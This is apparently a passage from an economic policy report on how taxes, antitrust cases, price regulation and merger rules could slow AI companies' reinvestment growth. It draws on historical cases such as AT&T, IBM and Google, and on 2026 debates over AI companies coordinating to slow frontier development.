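Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage, in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing share of it to expand. A tax on what people consume would then miss most of the economy. They show that taxing such systems is like harvesting a forest or a fish stock, where taking more now leaves less to grow. The best rate depends on how much less people value future income than present income.

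In an invented example, a stock of machines worth 100 grows by 20 percent a year when it reinvests everything, and is worth about 3,830 after 20 years. If people take 3 percent of the stock each year, it grows by 17 percent a year and reaches about 2,310. That is about 40 percent less, but people have had an income throughout. People would take less at first if they could wait longer for the money.

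A country that took 3 percent of its machines in tax each year would fall behind one that took nothing, and the gap would be wide after 20 years. Countries could agree on a common minimum rate to limit this, as more than 130 did for company profits in 2021. That agreement set a floor of 15 percent, but it took years to negotiate, and the American government has since won its own companies an exemption from much of it.

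## Slowing a loop through antitrust law and regulation

Antitrust law, which protects competition, and industry-specific regulation can restrict how a company earns its money, what it may buy, and whether it can keep its discoveries to itself. A tax takes part of a company's money but leaves it free to spend the rest. Each tool interrupts the reinvestment loop at a different point.

| Tool | Link it cuts | Main example |
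|---|---|---|
| Licensing order | Research no longer buys an exclusive lead | AT&T, 1956 |
| Separation order | Profits in one market no longer pay for growth in another | AT&T, 1956 and 1984 |
| Merger rules | Money no longer buys rivals | Reviews of AI partnerships since 2023 |
| Price regulation | The same sales bring in less revenue | American railways after 1906 |

Governments used these tools to protect customers and rivals, so none of the cases is a clean test of whether the tools can slow a loop. Some of them hold back the leading company but speed up the rest of its industry.

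### AT&T's patents

For most of the twentieth century AT&T ran the American telephone system. It owned most of the local phone companies and a manufacturer, Western Electric, which sold them nearly all their equipment. It also owned the research laboratory Bell Labs, whose scientists invented the transistor in 1947. AT&T funded all of this from customers' phone bills.

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. Seven years later the two sides settled with a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its roughly 7,800 existing patents without charging royalties.

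Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the decree to test whether opening up a dominant company's know-how leads others to invent more. They looked at later patents that cited Bell's, since a citation is a sign that the inventor built on the earlier work. Because citations also depend on a patent's age and field, they compared each Bell patent with closely matched patents from other owners. Any gap that opened after 1956 measures the effect of the free licences.

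The 1956 decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The working-paper version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017), put the rise in follow-on inventions at 17 percent and found that young and small companies accounted for most of it. Telecommunications probably saw no such increase because AT&T's phone companies kept buying from Western Electric, so rivals that could use the patents for free still had hardly anyone to sell to.

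The 17 percent figure measures patents, not sales or profits. It may also understate the effect of licensing, because Bell had licensed the transistor since 1952 for an advance payment of $25,000, and some of its most valuable know-how was already cheap.

The decree did not visibly slow AT&T's own research. Phone customers kept paying for Bell Labs, and its researchers wrote the Unix operating system in 1969. The free licences mostly helped other companies start their own reinvestment loops.

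A licensing order works like the copying in the two-company model. Suppose it makes the smaller company's spending as effective as if it were halfway between its actual level and the larger company's. With a returns exponent of 1.2, the larger company's lead in revenue shrinks from 100 percent to 11 percent in three years. But the two companies together earn 46 percent more with the order than without it, if neither takes customers from the other. A licensing order can therefore reduce concentration, but it is a poor way to slow AI as a whole.

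An order like the one that made AT&T share its technology in 1956 would be hard to write for AI. American patents then lasted 17 years, so the technology AT&T had to share was still valuable. AI companies keep most of their methods secret instead of patenting them, and open-weight models catch up with theirs within months. An order that took seven years to obtain would therefore have to cover models that nobody had built yet, and a company that had to share each new model immediately would have much less reason to pay to develop it.

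### Keeping profits in one market

The 1956 decree also confined AT&T to telephone service and other regulated communications. AT&T, which had invented the transistor, could not use its phone profits to enter the computer business. It licensed Unix cheaply to universities instead of marketing it. Gordon Moore of Intel later credited the lawsuit with helping independent chip makers get started.

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, arguing that the company was using its control of local phone lines to shut rivals such as MCI out of the markets for long-distance calls and equipment. AT&T settled in 1982, and on January 1, 1984 it handed its local networks to seven new regional companies. It kept long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and could now sell computers.

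AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to less than half by the late 1990s. In a later study of the break-up, Watzinger and Schnitzer found that American telecommunications patenting rose by about a fifth, and that companies outside the old Bell System accounted for the increase. Free patents alone had made no difference in this market. The comparison suggests that rivals need access to customers more than they need the leader's inventions.

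AT&T gained little from being free to spend phone profits on computers. It bought the computer maker NCR in 1991 for about $7.5 billion and spun it off five years later, when NCR was worth about half as much. So the 1956 ban may have hurt the company less than it seems.

IBM separated its products without a court order. In the late 1960s it made most of the mainframe computers in use and charged one price for the machine, software, training and support. Independent software companies had to compete with programs that IBM's customers got at no extra charge. In June 1969 IBM announced that it would price much of its software and services separately. It cut hardware prices by only 3 percent, so customers saw what the software cost them, and independent companies could sell against it.

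People who took part disagree about why IBM dropped its single price. Control Data, a competitor, had sued IBM in December 1968, and the Justice Department sued it for monopolisation in January 1969 after investigating for about two years. Watts Humphrey, who managed much of IBM's software work, later said the company's lawyers feared they could not defend the single price in court. The economist Franklin Fisher, IBM's main expert witness, argued that the single price had suited inexperienced customers and that IBM dropped it once they needed less help. Giving software away was also becoming expensive.

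The timing supports the lawyers' account, because IBM first said in December 1968 that it would change its pricing, when one lawsuit had just been filed and another was coming. But IBM kept charging separately after the government dropped its case in 1982, so the lawsuit was probably not its only reason.

Historians similarly disagree about why IBM bought the processor for its 1981 personal computer from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Some say 12 years of litigation had made the company cautious. Others point out that IBM wanted the machine ready within about a year and had no time to make everything itself.

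An order of this kind would affect AI companies unevenly. Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI, so there is nothing to separate. Google, by contrast, has included its Gemini models in its office subscriptions since 2025. Like the separation in Sanders's bill, an order would cut off Google's and Microsoft's AI from the companies' older profits, which would remove a threat to the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI.

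### Capping profits and prices

Regulators also controlled AT&T's profit directly. They set phone charges so that the company could cover its costs and earn a set return on its capital:

allowed revenue = operating costs + allowed rate of return × capital invested

A company with costs of 50, capital of 200 and an allowed return of 8 percent could charge its customers 66 in total.

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out that this rule can encourage a company to build more than it otherwise would. If investors would be content with 6 percent and the regulator allows 8, every extra $100 of capital brings the owners $2 a year more than they need. Later tests on electricity companies gave mixed results.

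The rule's bigger weakness as a way to slow AI is that an AI company's spending on compute and research would count as costs. Regulators treated research as a cost, so phone customers paid for Bell Labs through their bills. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so it had no profit to cap, and its loop could have continued under the rule. Because Anthropic owns few chips, the rule would also give it a reason to buy them instead of renting.

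A price cap works differently, because it stops the company from passing its costs on. In 1906 Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways, the power to set maximum rates. In 1910 it let the commission suspend any increase until the railway had justified it, and the next year the commission refused the railways a general increase. The average freight rate stayed at about three-quarters of a cent per ton-mile from 1906 to 1914, while wages and the cost of materials rose.

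The historian Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that this left the railways short of profit and credit while traffic was growing fast. They bought too few locomotives and wagons and built too little track at busy terminals. When war traffic overwhelmed them in 1917, the government took them over.

Critics answer that investment would have slowed anyway. The network was nearly complete, and its total length peaked in 1916. Some railways had wasted money buying others. The lawyer Louis Brandeis told the commission in 1910 that better management could save the railways a million dollars a day. Their operating income reached a record in 1916, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were starved of funds.

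The record is weak evidence against Martin because it came at the end of the period, when the war in Europe had filled the trains. The critics' point about the finished network is stronger. Rate control probably worsened a slowdown that also had other causes, and nobody has convincingly separated its effect from theirs.

In the one-company model, a price rule that permanently took 10 percent off revenue would cut growth from 40 to 26 percent a year if the exponent is 1. With an exponent of 0.8, revenue would level off about 41 percent lower than without the rule. Lower prices would bring in more customers, so the real effect would be smaller. It would arrive sooner than it did on the railways, because track lasts decades longer than chips.

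An AI price cap would be very hard to set, though. Token prices are falling so fast that a cap based on last year's prices would not limit today's, and a cap on a new model would have to be based on a guess about the model's value.

### The Google cases

The two American cases against Google come closest to an antitrust case about an AI company's source of cash. The government filed the first in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) reports that Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.

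In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying for default placement, partly because he thought AI already threatened Google's position in search. He did order Google to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive contracts, including those for the Gemini app. Google therefore can't pay phone makers to keep ChatGPT or Claude off their phones.

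In 2024 the Justice Department made an earlier proposal that went further into AI, asking the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Google is one of Anthropic's main suppliers of money and compute. The department dropped the demand in March 2025.

The government and Google have both appealed, and they asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The government wants to stop Google from paying to be the default search engine. The states describe a reinvestment loop in their filing, complaining that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google argues that it won by competing fairly, as MediaPost's *Google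 Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports.

A ban on the payments could leave Google with more money for data centres if few people switched to other search engines. Google would immediately save the roughly $20 billion a year that it pays Apple, almost as much as its parent company's capital spending in the third quarter of 2025. It would lose advertising revenue only as people switched.

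The government filed the second case, over Google's software for selling advertising space on websites, in January 2023 and won in April 2025. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to break up the business and ordered Google to make its tools work with rivals' products, share data and stop favoring itself in auctions. The Department of Justice (2026) says the court recognized that remedies should deny Google the scale and profits it gained illegally. But the order leaves Google its past profits and will affect future ones only if publishers and advertisers move to other tools.

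American agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come (Law360, *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*). The third defeat came in the case against Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 a judge ruled that Meta no longer had a monopoly, partly because TikTok had grown so large during the case.

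### Stakes in AI companies

Merger law could stop a rich company from buying its way into a rival's loop. By the end of 2024 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, according to Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. Authorities in three jurisdictions looked at such stakes:

- In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that it could not review Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic under merger law. It reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, after 15 months, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control.
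- The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. Marciniak notes that the Commission's work on generative AI still treats partnerships and access to cloud services as potential sources of market power.
- In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the companies to hand over documents and published a staff report in January 2025. It found that the deals required AI developers to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud, and warned that they could make switching harder. It did not challenge any of the deals.

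The legal test is whether the investor controls the company, and suppliers have been careful to avoid taking control. Private lawsuits have also had little success. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that in 2026 a judge dismissed the antitrust claim of ChatGPT users who objected to OpenAI's exclusive use of Microsoft's cloud.

If an authority blocked supplier financing, the AI developer's loop would slow more than the supplier's. Like a credit squeeze, a ban would probably hurt OpenAI most and might strengthen Google.

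Companies have also acquired rivals' know-how without buying the rivals. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection, including two of its founders, and paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August for about $2.7 billion. In December 2025 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to pay a reported $20 billion for a licence from its competitor Groq, and hired Groq's chief executive.

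American law requires companies to report large purchases of shares or assets before they complete them. A non-exclusive licence usually doesn't count as an asset, and neither does an employee who changes jobs, so Microsoft could take over Inflection's team within weeks. Britain's competition authority treated the Inflection deal as a merger but cleared it because Inflection was too small a competitor to matter. That reasoning makes sense for one deal, but a leader that makes ten such deals can still remove ten companies that might have overtaken it.

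### When antitrust law stands in the way of slowing down

All these measures are meant for companies that want to go faster. In September 2026 several companies said they wanted to slow down, and antitrust law became an obstacle.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed building AI only as fast as safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did. The next step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He wrote that some of this was legally difficult without government support, and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).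 Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the work need not wait for an exemption.

Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. They say the leaders' public replies to Amodei amounted to an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The case, Buist v. Anthropic, was at an early stage in October, and no court had yet allowed the four to represent other subscribers (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

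The plaintiffs' hardest task will be to show an agreement. The four executives publicly supported the same idea on the same day, but they may not have promised each other anything, and none of them named a speed. An actual promise would be legally risky. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned their exhaust.

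The two-company model illustrates why the companies want an agreement. Suppose two equal companies each reinvest 70 percent of their revenue, and one cuts that to 50 percent for a single year. After three years, the company that cut has 46 percent of their combined revenue if the exponent is 0.8, and 36 percent if it is 1.2. If both cut, each still has half. The lawsuit cites a July 2026 statement, signed by senior staff at several AI companies, about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

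Enforcers are suspicious because an agreement to spend less on research is profitable for everyone who signs it, whether or not it makes AI safer. In the same example, each company keeps 20 more of every 100 of revenue if both cut research spending. To tell a safety agreement from one made for profit, enforcers have to look at details such as who checks the safety work and whether the companies may also discuss prices, customers or compute purchases.

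The request went badly in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. Congress had been a little more open to the idea. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

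The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes seven answers from a panel of antitrust experts, most of whom thought an exemption unnecessary and wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering was dangerous. The court refused to weigh safety against competition. The panel is small and the Chamber is a business lobby, but the 1978 decision seriously weakens the argument that ordinary antitrust law will excuse a slowdown.

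AI labs take much less legal risk by sharing test results than by agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over antitrust waivers suggests. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, shared information and pooled resources as useful kinds of cooperation, and worries that fear of an investigation deters labs from them.

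Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. Its answer, called a business review letter, normally takes months, but in April 2020 the department took only days to clear a plan by medical suppliers to distribute pandemic equipment. Such a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

### How long the cases took

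The table shows how long each case took and how much a company would grow in that time at 40 percent a year, the growth rate in the one-company model with an exponent of 1.

| Case | Filed | Outcome | Years | Growth at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T's patents | January 1949 | Decree, January 1956 | 7.0 | 11-fold |
| IBM | January 1969 | Dropped, January 1982 | 13.0 | 79-fold |
| AT&T's break-up | November 1974 | Took effect January 1984 | 9.1 | 21-fold |
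| Google search | October 2020 | Remedies, September 2025, under appeal | 4.9 | 5-fold |
| Meta | December 2020 | Government lost, November 2025 | 4.9 | 5-fold |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | Remedies, September 2026 | 3.6 | 3.4-fold |

IBM's actual revenue rose almost fivefold during its antitrust case, from $7.2 billion to $34.4 billion. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 3.6-fold in the first nine months of 2026, more than the model company grows during the shortest case in the table.

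An antitrust case against an AI company would probably be out of date by the time of the verdict. If the government had sued OpenAI, then the market leader, on the day it sued Google in January 2023, and the case had taken as long, the court would have issued remedies in September 2026. By then, according to Menlo Ventures' figures, OpenAI had long since fallen behind Anthropic.

A long antitrust case can still change a company's behavior before the case ends. IBM unbundled its software 13 years before the government dropped its lawsuit against the company, and Google offered concessions in testimony. This effect is hard to measure because companies rarely admit that they held back for fear of a court ruling.

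Rules that exist before a dispute begins work faster, because nobody has to prove a monopoly first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes a law with mandatory testing, evaluators inside the companies and speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic also disclosed a training delay that month (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

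A legal speed limit would apply to the research loop, and it would slow the reinvestment loop only to the extent that better models bring in revenue. It would also remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other. Enacting the limit depends on Congress and on President Trump, who rejected the September calls for regulation.
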